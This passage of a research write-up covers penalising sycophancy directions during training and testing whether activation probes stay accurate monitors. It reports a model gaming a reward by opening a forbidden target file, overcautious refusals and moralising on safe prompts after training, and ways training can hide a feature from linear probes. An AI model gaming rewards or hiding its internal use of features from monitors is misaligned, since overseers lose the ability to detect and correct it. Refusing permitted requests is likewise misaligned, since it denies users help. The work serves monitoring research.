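If *z*·*v* is 2 and *g*·*v* is 0.5, the bracket equals 1. If the margin does not depend on *v*, then *g*·*v* is 0 and there is no penalty, however strongly the activation represents sycophancy. The aim is for the model to still represent sycophancy but no longer prefer an answer because of it.

The researchers measured sycophancy by asking multiple-choice questions, telling the model its answer was wrong and counting how often it gave in. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the average score on six ability tests was close to the normally trained model's. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B. Filtering the data or penalising individual answers did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall.

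### Does the direction survive as a monitor?

A direction that has been used as a training target may stop being a good detector, and laboratories increasingly want detectors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations could help catch problems that the written text doesn't reveal,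 but only if they remain accurate after training.

Fel and colleagues tested this for sycophancy. During training with the penalty, the AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a linear probe they kept refitting stayed perfect. The information had partly moved to a new direction but was still easy to read. A developer could therefore maintain accuracy by refitting the probe on labelled examples, but an outsider who kept using the old direction would have had a slightly worse detector without knowing it.

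They also identified two ways a penalised concept can become harder to recover. Training may erase it from the layer, as happened with the same kind of penalty in an image classifier, or leave it in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when an unwanted property is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, but the product of the two entries, which later layers can compute, is 1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent.

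Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the current linear direction of an unwanted feature from a small artificial network. When they did so every 10 steps or more often, linear probes detected almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly. The network also still used the feature, since its accuracy was 80 per cent and it could have reached at most 65 per cent without it. Updating the direction very often can therefore make the network's continued use of the feature harder to detect. None of their language-model experiments clearly showed this effect, but the largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the result holds for frontier models.

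How a probe's score is used in training affects whether the probe stays accurate. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to solve number puzzles without opening a file that contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15 to 100 per cent. When Fel and colleagues subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles honestly. Training that treats the score as a fixed number can lower it only by changing what the model writes, but if gradients flow through the score, training can also change how the model represents the same text. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, with such gradients, but was still 0.87 to 0.90 without them. Refitted probes reached at least 0.97 in both cases.

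The same contrast appeared when they trained two models to be less harmful: Mistral-7B-Instruct and a Llama 3 8B model that doesn't refuse requests. Training with a penalty backpropagated through the probe lowered the harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama, but it also lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.64 and 0.52, respectively. In a longer run on Mistral, the AUROC fell to 0.30, so the probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Training with a reward computed from a harm direction in a frozen copy of the original model lowered the harmfulness score to 0.01 and left the AUROC at about 0.85. Mistral's harm direction still rotated by about 50 degrees, so a direction can change a lot without making an existing detector useless.

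Training with the frozen copy raised the models' refusal rate on safe prompts that sounded dangerous from 2 per cent to between 14 and 20 per cent. When Fel and colleagues continued training, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless.
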